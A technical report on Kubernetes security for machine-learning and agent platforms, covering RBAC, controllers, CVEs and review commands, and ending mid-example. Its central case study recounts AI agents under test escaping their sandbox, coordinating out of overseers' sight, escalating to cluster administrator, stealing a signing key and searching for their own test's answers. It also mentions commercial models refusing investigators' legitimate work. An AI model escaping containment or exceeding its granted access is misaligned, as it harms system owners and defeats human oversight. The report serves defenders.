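# Securing Kubernetes clusters that run machine-learning and agent workloads

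## How Kubernetes controls access, and what machine-learning platforms add

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs on a group of machines and keeps them running. Many organisations use it for websites and databases, and many now also use it to train and serve models and to host notebooks and AI agents. The group of machines is called a *cluster*, and each machine is a *node*. Programs run in containers, which package them with the files they need. Kubernetes runs containers in *pods*. A pod is the smallest unit it runs and holds one or more containers that share a network address.

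People and programs usually manage a Kubernetes cluster by sending requests to a central service, the *API server*, to read or change objects such as pods, stored passwords or training jobs. Each object describes a desired state. Programs called *controllers* watch the objects and change the cluster to match them. Kubernetes has mature mechanisms for deciding who may write an object, but it does much less to check what a controller does afterwards. This matters for machine-learning platforms because they consist largely of controllers.

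Most clusters serve several teams, and *namespaces* divide each cluster into named parts. An administrator can limit a person's permissions to one namespace. Some objects, such as nodes, are cluster-scoped, which means they sit outside every namespace and affect the whole cluster. The details below describe Kubernetes 1.36, although the Kubernetes project released version 1.37 on 26 August 2026.

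### One training job, from request to pods

Suppose a data scientist, Ines, wants to fine-tune a language model on five pods with two GPUs each. Her team works in a namespace named `vision`. Her platform includes Kubeflow Trainer, part of the Kubeflow family of open-source machine-learning tools, so she writes a few lines of Python and calls a function. The Python library handles all contact with Kubernetes, according to *Democratizing AI Model Training on Kubernetes*, Kubeflow's announcement of Trainer's second version. Ines may never see the object that the library sends to the API server.

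That object is a `TrainJob`. It specifies the code to run, the dataset and model to fetch, the number of pods, and a template to build on. Kubernetes has no built-in `TrainJob` type, so whoever installed Trainer added one with a *custom resource definition*, which gives the API server the type's name and schema. Each `TrainJob` is then a *custom resource*. A custom resource alone is only stored data, according to the Kubernetes project's guide to extensions, and it needs a controller to have any effect. A controller that manages custom resources for a particular application is often called an *operator*.

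**Authentication.** The request arrives over an encrypted connection, and the API server tries its authentication modules in turn until one identifies the caller. If none does, the server rejects the request. *Security*, the Kubernetes project's guide for administrators, lists client certificates and several kinds of token among the options. A successful module returns a username and perhaps some group names. These are plain strings because Kubernetes keeps no user records, so a new account with the same name as a deleted one inherits any permissions still attached to that name.

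**Authorisation.** Next the API server compares the username, the action and the type of object with its rules. Most clusters use *role-based access control*, or RBAC. In Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* the project defines four kinds of object for it. A *Role* lists permissions within one namespace. A *ClusterRole* is a similar list that belongs to no namespace. A *RoleBinding* grants either kind of list to people or programs inside one namespace, and a *ClusterRoleBinding* grants a ClusterRole across the whole cluster. A reviewer who reads only a ClusterRole therefore cannot tell how far it reaches; that depends on the binding. For Ines, a Role like this would do, together with a RoleBinding that names her:

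```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  namespace: vision
  name: trainjob-user
rules:
- apiGroups: ["trainer.kubeflow.org"]
  resources: ["trainjobs"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "create"]
```

RBAC permissions are additive, and there are no deny rules, so an administrator cannot grant access to everything in a namespace and then exclude the stored passwords. To revoke a permission, the administrator has to find every binding that grants it. Even that does not work for members of the built-in group `system:masters`, who bypass RBAC.

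RBAC also does not check most of what an object contains. The Kubernetes project states that authorisation works on whole resource types and does not look at arbitrary fields. If Ines may create a `TrainJob` in `vision`, RBAC lets her create one with any container image and any settings that the type allows.

**Admission control.** Kubernetes first checks a request's content at admission, after authorisation and before storage. Admission controllers can change or refuse a request, and one refusal is enough to reject it. They act on requests that create, modify, delete or connect to an object, but not on plain reads. Some are part of the API server. Others are *admission webhooks*, outside services that the API server calls over the network. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, mutating webhooks run first and may rewrite the object, then validating webhooks run and may reject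 it. A webhook that enforces a security rule belongs in the validating group, since a mutating webhook may receive a version of the object that another one later changes. Policy engines such as OPA Gatekeeper and Kyverno apply an administrator's written rules at this stage.

**Storage.** The API server checks the object against its schema and writes it to the cluster's database, etcd. If the administrator has set up audit logging, the API server also logs the request. Ines's `TrainJob` now exists, but nothing has run yet.

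**The controllers.** Trainer's controller watches for new `TrainJob` objects and combines Ines's with the template she named, called a *runtime*. Kubeflow's *Runtime Guide* assigns runtimes to platform administrators, who can offer one to the whole cluster or, in another form, to a single namespace. Under a newer interface, which Kubeflow's *Runtime Patches* documents, a queueing system and admission webhooks can also each attach a patch to the same `TrainJob`, and one of Trainer's own webhooks merges the patches.

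According to the tutorial site DevOpsCube, Trainer converts the `TrainJob` into a JobSet, an object for groups of jobs that have to run together. The JobSet controller creates ordinary Jobs, and Kubernetes' built-in Job controller creates the pods. A scheduler then picks a node for each pod, and the kubelet, a program on every node, starts the containers.

Ines made only one request. Controllers made the later ones, each using its own *service account*, the identity that a program in the cluster uses to call the API server. The API server puts these requests through the same stages but checks them against the controller's permissions, not Ines's. Five pods running code she chose therefore appear in her namespace, even though the Role above does not let her create pods.

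Controllers are meant to act on users' behalf, and this is usually harmless, but the identity on a request then no longer shows on whose behalf it was made. For example, Kubernetes can enforce a built-in security standard on pods, and an administrator can exempt named users from it. The Kubernetes project warns against exempting a controller's service account, because the exemption would then cover everyone who can create the type of object that the controller reads. A privileged program that uses its permissions for somebody who lacks them is a *confused deputy*, and a controller can easily become one if it follows fields in a user's object without checking them.

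### What a running pod can reach

The five pods also have an identity, separate from the controller's, because every pod runs under a service account in its own namespace. If nobody names one, Kubernetes assigns the namespace's default account. It also places a token for the account inside the pod unless someone turns this off. Since version 1.22, these tokens have been short-lived, and Kubernetes renews them automatically. On a cluster with RBAC, the default account can do almost nothing beyond listing the types of object that exist. Giving it more permissions is risky because every pod in the namespace that doesn't name another account gets them too.

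Passwords, keys and access tokens for other systems are stored in *Secret* objects. Their values are only encoded, and the database stores them unencrypted until someone configures encryption. A pod can receive a Secret as a file or an environment variable. Anyone allowed to create pods in a namespace can therefore obtain the Secrets there, even without permission to read them through the API server. They can also run a pod under any service account in the namespace and so gain that account's permissions.

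The Kubernetes project extends this warning from pods to "workload resources that manage Pods", and a `TrainJob` is one. How much of the danger applies to a custom resource depends on which pod settings it exposes. But the project's general conclusion is that administrators should treat boundaries within a namespace as weak and use separate namespaces for groups that should not trust each other.

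Namespaces do not separate network traffic, however. By default, every pod can connect to every other pod in the cluster, regardless of namespace, and Kubernetes does not encrypt the traffic. The cluster's name service also resolves names across all namespaces, which makes other teams' services easy to find. A *network policy* restricts connections for the pods it selects. Once a policy selects a pod for incoming traffic, the pod accepts only connections from its own node and those that some policy allows. Outgoing traffic works in much the same way but needs its own rule. The rules at both ends must allow a connection between two pods.

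The API server and the pod network have opposite defaults. A new user has almost no permissions at the API server until an administrator grants some, while a new pod's network is open until an administrator restricts it. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, the network plugin enforces these restrictions, so a cluster whose plugin doesn't support network policies will store a policy without enforcing it.

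Pods on the same node share its operating-system kernel. A flaw in the kernel or in the container software can let a program break out of its container, and it may then reach other containers on the same machine. Virtual machines isolate programs more strongly, but they are somewhat slower and less convenient.

### The controllers of a machine-learning platform

Trainer is one of several controllers that a machine-learning platform typically installs. Kubeflow also includes Katib, Pipelines and Notebooks. KServe runs finished models, Kueue queues jobs for scarce hardware, and Ray spreads Python programs across many machines.

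| Component | What a user asks for | What follows in the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Kubeflow Pipelines | A workflow, such as cleaning data, training and then testing | A pod for each step |
| Kubeflow Trainer | A `TrainJob` | A JobSet, its Jobs, and their pods |
| Katib | An `Experiment`, which searches for good training settings | A series of trials, each a job with different settings |
| Kubeflow Notebooks | A `Notebook` | A long-running pod with a coding environment that the user opens in a browser |
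| KServe | An `InferenceService` | Pods that load a model and answer queries, with a network address for them |
| Kueue | A place in a queue for a job | Usually no new pods; Kueue holds the job back until the team's quota has room |
| Ray, through the KubeRay operator | A `RayCluster`, `RayJob` or `RayService` | A head pod, worker pods, and a service for reaching them |

Nearly every component in the table leads to pods being created, and in most cases the user chooses what runs in them. Kueue is the exception, but it also needs extensive permissions because it has to stop and release jobs belonging to every team it serves. The components can also be chained. A pipeline step can submit a `TrainJob`, and Katib can run its trials as training jobs, so a person's request may pass through three or four controllers before the pod starts.

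A mistake in an operator can do more harm when the operator has access to more of the cluster. Red Hat's *What are Kubernetes Operators?* distinguishes operators that manage a single namespace, or a fixed set of them, from those that watch the whole cluster and hold cluster-wide permissions. The company's security engineers want a justification for every cluster-wide operator. A platform team that serves thirty research groups has an obvious one, because a single shared copy of Trainer is far easier to maintain than thirty. However, the shared copy needs a service account that has rights in all thirty namespaces and acts on objects that any of the groups can write.

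A custom resource definition adds no running code by itself, but the packages that contain one often also include a third-party program and new role definitions. The Kubernetes project lists both among the things to know before an installation. An administrator who thinks of the installation as "adding training jobs" may not have read the program's code or the role definitions.

### How these workloads differ from a web application

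Research platforms are meant to run code that nobody has reviewed, whereas most of the code on a cluster that runs an online shop has passed through review and an automated build. Trainer's Python library takes a function the user has just written and runs it in every pod of the job, and a notebook gives its user something close to a command line. Controls that depend on knowing the code in advance, such as lists of approved container images, still help but cover less, because an approved image that includes Python will run any Python code it receives. According to Kubeflow's *Overview*, the `TrainJob` type covers PyTorch, JAX, DeepSpeed, XGBoost and other frameworks, so a single permission gives access to all of them. The Kubernetes project discusses sandboxing untrusted code by running each pod in a virtual machine or behind a substitute kernel.

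These pods also hold valuable credentials. A training job has to fetch a dataset and usually a starting model, then save the result. In Kubeflow's example of fine-tuning a Llama model, the user passes in a personal access token for Hugging Face, the site that hosts the model. For jobs that use MPI, an older standard for communication between machines, Trainer generates SSH keys so that the pods can connect to one another. An attacker who steals a data-store key from a training pod may need no Kubernetes permission to use it, because the data is often outside the cluster.

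Idle GPUs are expensive, so organisations tend to pool them and let teams queue. Kubernetes' usual mechanism allocates GPUs in whole units, and the Kubernetes project specifies that a cluster cannot allocate more of them than it has or let two containers share one. An administrator could reserve certain nodes for each team, which would limit what a program could reach if it broke out of its container. But reserved nodes stand idle whenever their team has nothing to run, and the teams would still share an API server. Pooling saves enough money that many clusters will be shared more closely than their security engineers would like.

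AI agents complicate this further. An agent is a program in which a language model decides, step by step, which tools to call and which commands to run. An administrator can ask the developer of an ordinary program which requests it makes and grant only those, but an agent's requests can't be listed in advance. The agent may attempt anything its tools and token permit, because it misread the task, because a document it read contained hostile instructions, or because a forbidden action was a quicker way to finish the task. Agents can also be the intruders, as they were at Hugging Face in July 2026.

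### Two starting points

The attacks and defences in the rest of the report start from one of two positions. *Breaking the Bulkhead* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a study of security flaws in Kubernetes operators, includes both in its threat model.

One kind of attacker is a legitimate user whose permissions are limited to a single namespace. This could be Ines, a colleague with a grudge, or somebody who has stolen her login. Such a user can create custom resources in `vision`, and perhaps pods. She cannot access cluster-scoped objects, anything in another team's namespace, or the pod in which a controller runs, so she can influence a controller only through what she writes in her own objects. Chen and colleagues consider this attacker more realistic than the one in earlier studies, who already controlled a vulnerable program's container. They are surely right about shared research clusters,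 where every member of every team has this kind of access from the first day.

The other is a compromised pod. An outsider may have got in through a flaw in a model server or a malicious Python package, or an agent running in the pod may have gone beyond its task. Whoever controls the pod has its service account token, Secrets and network connections, and shares a kernel with other pods on the same node. Chen and colleagues assume that the compromised application also has permissions in its namespace. Many notebooks and pipeline steps do, because they need to start jobs. A plain model server on the default service account may have almost none, in which case the open network matters more than the API server.

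It is easy to move from one position to the other. A user who can create pods can start one and work from inside it, and a pod whose service account can create training jobs has much the same power as Ines.

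## What happened in the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where people publish and download machine-learning models and datasets. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its production systems, including several Kubernetes clusters. No other intrusion into a Kubernetes-based AI platform has such a detailed public record. The agents got in through software flaws but then advanced mostly by using credentials and permissions that the company's configuration allowed.

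Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, the first at 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July and the last at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. According to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 44% of the actions fell on Saturday 11 July, when the agents moved through Kubernetes and into the internal network. The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, and the rest of the time on preparations elsewhere.

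At first Hugging Face did not know whose agents these were. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that they were its own. In a later technical report, it attributed the intrusion mainly to an internal-only research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol also taking part. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could attack computer systems, with certain safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The agents escaped the isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw in software connected to it, then used a third party's computing sandbox as a base. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for its own credentials to be revoked and found that they already had been, because the attacker had used them.

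Researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and found that roughly 700 agents had worked together on the intrusion, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). The agents coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hugging Face, whose earlier reports describe a single agent, inferred that the attacker was trying to steal the solutions to ExploitGym, the set of hacking tasks that OpenAI was using for the test. An intruder with that aim had no reason to destroy anything.

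### From one pod to several clusters

Hugging Face processes datasets that users upload, and a dataset can include a configuration file. Flaws in the program that does this let the agents obtain the secrets in a production pod and then run their own code there. The program was inside the company's perimeter and acted on an outsider's file without checking it well enough, which is also how a controller becomes a confused deputy. From then on, the agents worked from the compromised pod and rarely needed another software flaw.

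The pod could reach the cloud provider's metadata service, where a machine gets credentials for its own identity. With the node's credentials, the agents could call the API server as the node. Nodes routinely request service account tokens for the pods they run, and the agents used the same function to get 24-hour tokens for a storage driver, a program that attaches disks to pods.

The storage driver's ClusterRole let it create pods anywhere in the cluster. At 19:53 UTC on 11 July, the agents used this permission to start a privileged pod with access to the node's own files, which gave them full control of the node. No admission rule blocked the pod. The agents spread to eleven nodes using pods that replaced themselves, so deleting the pods would not have removed the agents.

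The agents also read the cluster's Secrets, including one object that held 136 keys. They found a key to the company's private network there, and by the next day they could reach 181 devices on it. They also found the credential for a connector, an internal service that several clusters shared. Because of a setup mistake, the connector's account belonged to `system:masters`, the group that bypasses RBAC. The agents used the credential at 22:43 and became administrators of two clusters within one second, according to the timeline that trackr.live quotes.

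The cluster's Secrets also held the private key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. With a copy of it, the agents could issue valid tokens themselves. The trackr.live article describes this as the most worrying step. Unlike a stolen token, which expires, a stolen signing key works until every service stops trusting it. The tokens that the agents signed also left no record at the service that normally issues them. Hugging Face replaced the key, but services often cache the list of keys they trust, sometimes for hours, so a replacement does not take effect everywhere at once.

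Encrypting the cluster's database, as Amazon's managed Kubernetes service has done by default since version 1.28, would not have protected this key. The API server decrypts a Secret for any caller permitted to read it, and by this stage the agents had that permission.

The table sets each excessive grant beside the class of control that bears on it.

| What the configuration allowed | Class of control | What the control leaves open |
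|---|---|---|
| Pods could fetch the node's credentials from the metadata service | Network restrictions on pods | Pods that share the node's own network may still reach the service |
| A storage driver could create pods in every namespace | A narrower role for the driver, and an admission rule against privileged pods | Some system components need privileged pods, so the rule needs exceptions |
| A shared connector's account belonged to `system:masters` | Regular review of the group's members, and a separate, limited account for each cluster | A stolen credential still works in its own cluster |
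| A token-signing key was readable among the cluster's Secrets | Key management, with a separate service that signs on request and never releases the key | A compromised program that may request signatures can still obtain false tokens |

To address the gap in the last row, the trackr.live article proposes that the signing service check each token's intended user, purpose and lifetime before signing it, and keep its own log.

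Accounts of the incident disagree about which mistake mattered most. The trackr.live article calls the storage driver's role the most damaging permission error, while noze gives most weight to the connector. The connector seems to have mattered more, because its account opened other clusters, while the driver's role exposed only one. It is unclear whether fixing any single grant would have stopped the agents. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of their 17,600 actions failed. They kept trying other routes. Blocking the metadata service would have closed the path they took, but the agents would still have had the pod's own secrets and network access.

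### What the agents reached

The only customer content they accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a link to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a related set of tasks. They also read operational records of search queries, according to the summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). They read an internal database but did not change it, and network records rule out bulk copying. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and its published packages and container images were clean.

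The agents obtained a credential that could write to a few of the company's internal source code repositories. They opened a pull request, a proposed code change, to test the automated build system. A policy on what the build system may execute, one of the few controls that worked, prevented malicious changes to the build scripts from taking effect. noze reports that a review found no unauthorised commits or branches, which is hard to reconcile with a pull request unless the review defined those terms narrowly. It is safer to conclude only that no change reached released software.

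The limited damage is weak evidence of how well the clusters were defended. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, observed that the agent made every destructive request to the cloud provider as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. An intruder who wanted to delete data or demand a ransom would have had the same administrator rights on the same two clusters.

Most of these details come from Hugging Face, the victim. Its investigators retrieved some of the agents' own logs from the outside sandbox and matched them with the company's platform logs, so the company assembled both sets of records. METR's investigation covers how the agents behaved and cooperated, and is a weaker check on how Hugging Face had configured its clusters. A separate report, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, draws on traces that the agents left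 in public. It confirms that the agents mapped the company's Kubernetes cluster, and it found that they searched the company's Slack messages for information about their test. The figure of five datasets therefore covers customer content and leaves out much of what the agents read.

### Why the alerts brought no timely response

Several parts of Hugging Face's monitoring raised alerts. The company uses a language model to sort security alerts, and according to the 16 July disclosure, correlating those alerts revealed the compromise. The later timeline is more critical, and the two detailed summaries of it disagree about what went wrong. According to noze, nothing combined the separate alerts while the attack was under way, whereas trackr.live reports that the system did correlate them but neither raised their severity nor called the engineers on duty.

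The trackr.live version fits the other evidence better. It is consistent with the disclosure's account of correlation and with Hugging Face's remedy, which was to change its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The agents did most of their work in the clusters on a Saturday. The disclosure, published on a Thursday, dates the detection and response to "earlier this week", which suggests that nobody acted before the Monday. By then the agents had had administrator access to two clusters for more than a day. They gained that access less than three hours after getting their first privileged pod, so even a team that checked its alerts every morning would have been too late to prevent this.

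The investigators first sent the attack logs to commercial models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need it. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, which made the logs hard to read, and a simple search found only a quarter of the secrets that the investigators eventually recovered. Replacing only those would have left most of the stolen credentials in use.

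### What Hugging Face changed

The company closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised nodes and replaced the affected credentials. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised users to replace their access tokens. It also blocked all pods from the metadata service and introduced stricter admission controls on its clusters, although the disclosure does not specify the rules. A rule against privileged pods that mount the node's files would have been the most direct defence against the attack of 11 July, provided the storage driver's account was not exempt.

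The clean-up was larger than the list of stolen data suggests. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which draws on the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). The agents had left files from their hacking exercises across the company's systems. The team struggled to tell these files from real malicious code and rebuilt any machine it was unsure about.

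Hugging Face concluded from the incident that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." This is plausible, but speed explains only part of what happened. As the trackr.live article points out, a person with the connector's credential could have taken over the same clusters within a morning. Automation mattered more for finding that credential, because the agents could try thousands of routes over a weekend and replace each one that failed. An automated intruder also doesn't need advanced techniques. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* notes that Anthropic checked its own tests and disclosed that three Claude models had entered three organisations' production systems, using methods as basic as exploiting weak passwords.

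### The 2020 mining campaign against Kubeflow

Intruders had targeted machine-learning clusters with excess permissions years earlier. In April 2020, Microsoft's cloud security team noticed the same suspicious container image on many customers' clusters, most of which ran Kubeflow. The image contained a cryptocurrency miner. Microsoft's *Misconfigured Kubeflow workloads are a security risk* reported tens of affected clusters and described the campaign as the first the team had seen that targeted Kubeflow specifically. Machines used to train models are well suited to mining because they are powerful and often have GPUs.

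Kubeflow's dashboard was reachable only from inside the cluster by default, and users had to connect to it through the API server. Microsoft believed that some administrators had exposed it to the internet for convenience. Anyone who found an exposed dashboard could use Kubeflow to start containers. An intruder could create a notebook from an image of their choice, or open an ordinary notebook and use its service account, which by default could deploy containers in its namespace. Microsoft advised administrators to require authentication, keep the dashboard off the public internet, allow only trusted images and monitor what was running.

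The miners needed far less access than the agents did in 2026. They wanted computing power, and permission to start containers in a single namespace was enough to get it.

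## Deciding who may create custom resources

Machine-learning platforms give most of their users the permission that miners exploited in 2020. They often grant it through a custom resource, sometimes without the administrator's knowledge. A review of users' permissions therefore has to cover pods and every other type of object that can start a program or redirect traffic.

### Why creating a workload is a strong permission

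To create a role in Kubernetes, a person must already hold every permission in it, and to create a binding, they must hold every permission in the role it grants. The only exceptions are for people with the special permissions `escalate` or `bind`. The API server makes no such check when someone creates a pod, even if the pod runs under a service account with far more permissions than its creator has.

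Anyone who can create pods in a namespace can therefore use at least the permissions of its most powerful service account. According to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, they can also access the namespace's configuration objects and storage volumes. If a deployment tool in `vision` runs under an account that can write to every namespace, everyone who can create pods in `vision` can do so too. Moving the tool to its own namespace is often easier than revoking the team's permission to create pods.

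Kubernetes comes with three roles for granting ordinary users access to a namespace. The `view` role allows reading most objects but not Secrets, because a Secret can contain a service account's credentials. By default, the `edit` role allows reading and writing most objects, including Secrets and pods. The `admin` role also lets users create roles and role bindings in the namespace, so they can add editors without asking the platform team.

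Permission to create a `TrainJob` can be as powerful as permission to create pods if the controller passes pod settings through unchecked. Reviewers should assume it does until someone has examined the controller. They should also review permission to update or patch such custom resources, since changing one can also make a controller start new pods.

### How users gain permissions that nobody gave them by name

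Installing Trainer adds a resource type to the cluster that the `edit` role did not previously cover. Users with that role cannot use the new type until someone writes a rule that allows it. *Cluster Role Aggregation*, the Kubernetes design proposal on this problem, argues that the built-in roles have intended purposes, such as managing a namespace's content, and should keep serving them as new types are added.

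The solution is *role aggregation*. An extension's package includes a ClusterRole with the label `rbac.authorization.k8s.io/aggregate-to-edit: "true"`, and a built-in Kubernetes controller copies that ClusterRole's rules into `edit`. Similar labels exist for `view` and `admin`. Many extensions rely on this, including KubeVirt, which runs virtual machines on Kubernetes and extends all three roles by default.

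Aggregation saves a lot of work, but it can also expand the permissions that existing bindings grant. Someone who received the `edit` role two years ago to maintain a website may now be able to start training jobs. The binding has not changed, so a reviewer who looks only for new bindings will miss the added permission. Deleting the extra rule from `edit` does not help, because the controller overwrites manual changes to an aggregated role. The administrator has to change the labelled ClusterRole instead.

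A wildcard rule that allows every action on every type in an API group also covers types that a later version adds.

Users can also get permission through Kubernetes' built-in groups. The API server places every caller it can identify in the group `system:authenticated`. This includes service accounts, so a role bound to the group gives the same permissions to any pod that holds a service account token. The group's other members depend on how people log in. On GKE, Google's managed Kubernetes service, they include everyone with a Google account, according to Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC*. Google therefore sees little practical difference between this group and the one for unauthenticated callers. A narrower group, `system:serviceaccounts`, contains every service account in the cluster and no people.

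### Three excessive grants on machine-learning platforms

Three published flaws show how these grants go wrong. Each has a number in the public CVE catalogue and a CVSS severity score out of ten.

| Flaw | Who held the excess permission | Score | Versions with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-10725, OpenShift AI | Every authenticated user | 9.9 | 2.16.3, 2.19.3, 2.21.1, 2.22.2, and an update for 2.24 |
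| CVE-2026-18951, OpenShift AI | Every namespace editor | 8.8 | 3.4.3, and updates for 3.3 and 3.5 |
| CVE-2026-47237, Kubeflow | Every editor of a Kubeflow namespace | 8.0 | 26.03-rc.1 |

OpenShift AI, Red Hat's machine-learning platform, runs on the company's own version of Kubernetes. Its operator installed the queueing system Kueue and a ClusterRoleBinding that let all authenticated users create Jobs in any namespace. A Job can run under any service account in its namespace, and some namespaces contain service accounts with administrator rights. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-10725*, a data scientist with an ordinary notebook account could become administrator of the whole cluster.

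The binding seems to have been a larger mistake than the role itself, although the title of CIRCL's *CVE-2025-10725 (GCVE-0-2025-10725)* (2025), a copy of the catalogue entry, attributes the vulnerability to an "overly permissive clusterrole". Kueue's *Setup RBAC* recommends granting a batch user's permissions to one team in its own namespace, where they are fairly modest. Red Hat's workaround changes only the binding.

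As on many platforms, the operator complicates that workaround by restoring the binding whenever somebody edits it. The administrator first has to add an annotation that stops the operator from reverting changes, then replace `system:authenticated` with the name of a group that does not exist. If the group is real, its members gain the permissions. Once the update is in place, the administrator should delete the binding. On the 2.16 line, Red Hat instead suggests removing Kueue if nobody needs it.

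Three Red Hat employees found the flaw. The company received the report on 19 September 2025 and published it ten days later with the first fixes, including *RHSA-2025:16981* (2025) for version 2.16.3. Open Data Hub, the open-source project behind the product, fixed its operator in version 3.0.0.

In August 2026, Red Hat disclosed that its version of Kubeflow Trainer let anyone with the `edit` role create, change and delete `TrainJob` objects. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-18951* notes that the original Kubeflow software does not give the role this permission. A security audit had found the rule among Red Hat's additions. An administrator who had read only Kubeflow's documentation would have had no reason to expect the permission.

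An editor can already run pods under any service account in the namespace, so the extra permission adds little on its own. It is dangerous because of a separate flaw, which let a `TrainJob` pass almost any pod setting to a privileged controller. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-18951 odh-training-operator-rhel9* (2026) lists access to the node's files among the possible results. The aggregated rule gave every editor in the cluster access to that flaw, not just people with an explicit grant for training jobs. This wider access matters most where admission rules are stricter for users than for controllers.

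Red Hat recommends removing the aggregation label and granting access to training jobs through explicit bindings. If a platform needs aggregation for convenience, the company suggests a separate role for training users. It also warns that namespace administrators may not realise which permissions `edit` grants. Trainer v2 was still a preview feature in OpenShift AI 3.4, so a review should cover preview features as well as supported ones.

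The same audit found an equivalent flaw in the older training operator, which handles types such as `PyTorchJob` and `TFJob`. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-18982 odh-training-operator-rhel9* (2026) reports that the company's version had added these types to both `edit` and `admin`. It offers no workaround for this flaw that meets the company's criteria, so the remaining remedy is to update. Red Hat released version 3.4.3 with fixes for both flaws on 11 August 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2026-18982* (2026) also lists a fixed build for the older 2.25 line, but the entry for the `TrainJob` flaw does not mention one.

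Red Hat's severity labels are a poor guide to which flaw to fix first. The company rated the 2025 flaw Important and the `TrainJob` flaw Critical, although the 2025 flaw has the higher score and let an attacker take control of the entire cluster. Red Hat said it chose the lower label because an attacker needs to log in, but that is equally true of the `TrainJob` flaw, and everybody on a shared research platform has a login.

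**Routing rules for namespace editors.** The Kubeflow flaw involved a custom resource that creates no pods. Kubeflow uses Istio to direct network traffic between services, and all Kubeflow users enter through one shared Istio gateway. Anyone with the `kubeflow-edit` role could write Istio routing rules in their own namespace and attach them to that gateway. An attacker could use a rule like this to collect other users' login tokens and take over their accounts.

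The security firm ERNW found the flaw and described it in *CVE-2026-47237* on its blog, Insinuator. Kubeflow's notebooks and pipelines run under a service account with the same role, so a compromised notebook would have been enough to exploit the flaw. If Kubeflow was set to create a namespace automatically for each new user, anyone who could log in could have exploited it.

Kubeflow fixed the problem by removing the Istio permissions from the role, but sources disagree about which release first contained the fix. ERNW describes installations before version 1.10 as vulnerable and dates the code change to 8 March 2025. OSV's *CVE-2026-47237* (2026) reproduces the official entry, which GitHub issued for the project. That entry gives 26.03-rc.1 as the first fixed release and lists three release candidates of 1.10 as affected. Kubeflow (2026) dates the full 26.03 release to 22 March 2026. ERNW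 may still be right about 1.10, because INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47237* links the official entry to the same code change, but administrators should follow the official entry and treat every release before 26.03-rc.1 as vulnerable. Those who cannot upgrade yet can find out whether their own cluster is affected by checking whether `kubeflow-edit` still allows writing to `networking.istio.io`.

Other packaged versions of Kubeflow are worth checking in the same way. ERNW names nine that probably have the flaw, including those for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. It inferred this from the permissions in each package and did not test the attack on any of the nine.

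NVD's *CVE-2026-47237 Detail* (2026) gives the publication date as 21 July 2026, sixteen months after the code change. Until then, scanners that matched software versions against the CVE catalogue had no entry to report. ERNW traced the permission back to at least September 2019, so a reviewer could have found the problem at any point since then by asking why notebook users could write routing rules.

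### Reviewing permissions step by step

Start by listing the types. An administrator can ask the API server for every type that accepts new objects, then sort the list by what each type does. The types that need attention are those that start pods, redirect traffic, or refer to anything outside their own namespace. The table of machine-learning components earlier in the report covers most of the types that start pods, but an installed cluster usually has others. These commands only read from the cluster:

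```sh
# Types that accept new objects
kubectl api-resources --verbs=create

# Can Ines create a TrainJob in her namespace?
kubectl auth can-i create trainjobs.trainer.kubeflow.org \
  --namespace vision --as ines

# ClusterRoles that add their rules to "edit"
kubectl get clusterroles \
  -l rbac.authorization.k8s.io/aggregate-to-edit=true
```

The next step is to find out who can write each of those types. The second command checks one identity at a time, and the reviewer has to add each of Ines's groups or the result will omit permissions that come from them. A complete list needs a script or plug-in that reads all roles and bindings together. The list should include service accounts and count wildcard rules as grants of every type they match. It should also include people who hold `escalate`, `bind` or `impersonate`, because they can obtain the permission.

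The reviewer should then look for grants that don't name specific recipients. The third command finds the ClusterRoles that extend `edit`, and the reviewer should repeat it with the labels for `admin` and `view`. For broad groups, Google Cloud publishes commands that list every binding to `system:authenticated`, `system:unauthenticated` and `system:anonymous`. On GKE, these commands should return only three ClusterRoleBindings, `system:basic-user`, `system:discovery` and `system:public-info-viewer`, and no RoleBindings. Other versions of Kubernetes may include more defaults, so it is best to compare the results with a fresh installation. The reviewer should also search for bindings to `system:serviceaccounts`.

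Each excessive grant now has to go or become narrower. A separate role for training users, as Red Hat suggests, could look like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: ClusterRole
metadata:
  name: training-user   # no aggregation label
rules:
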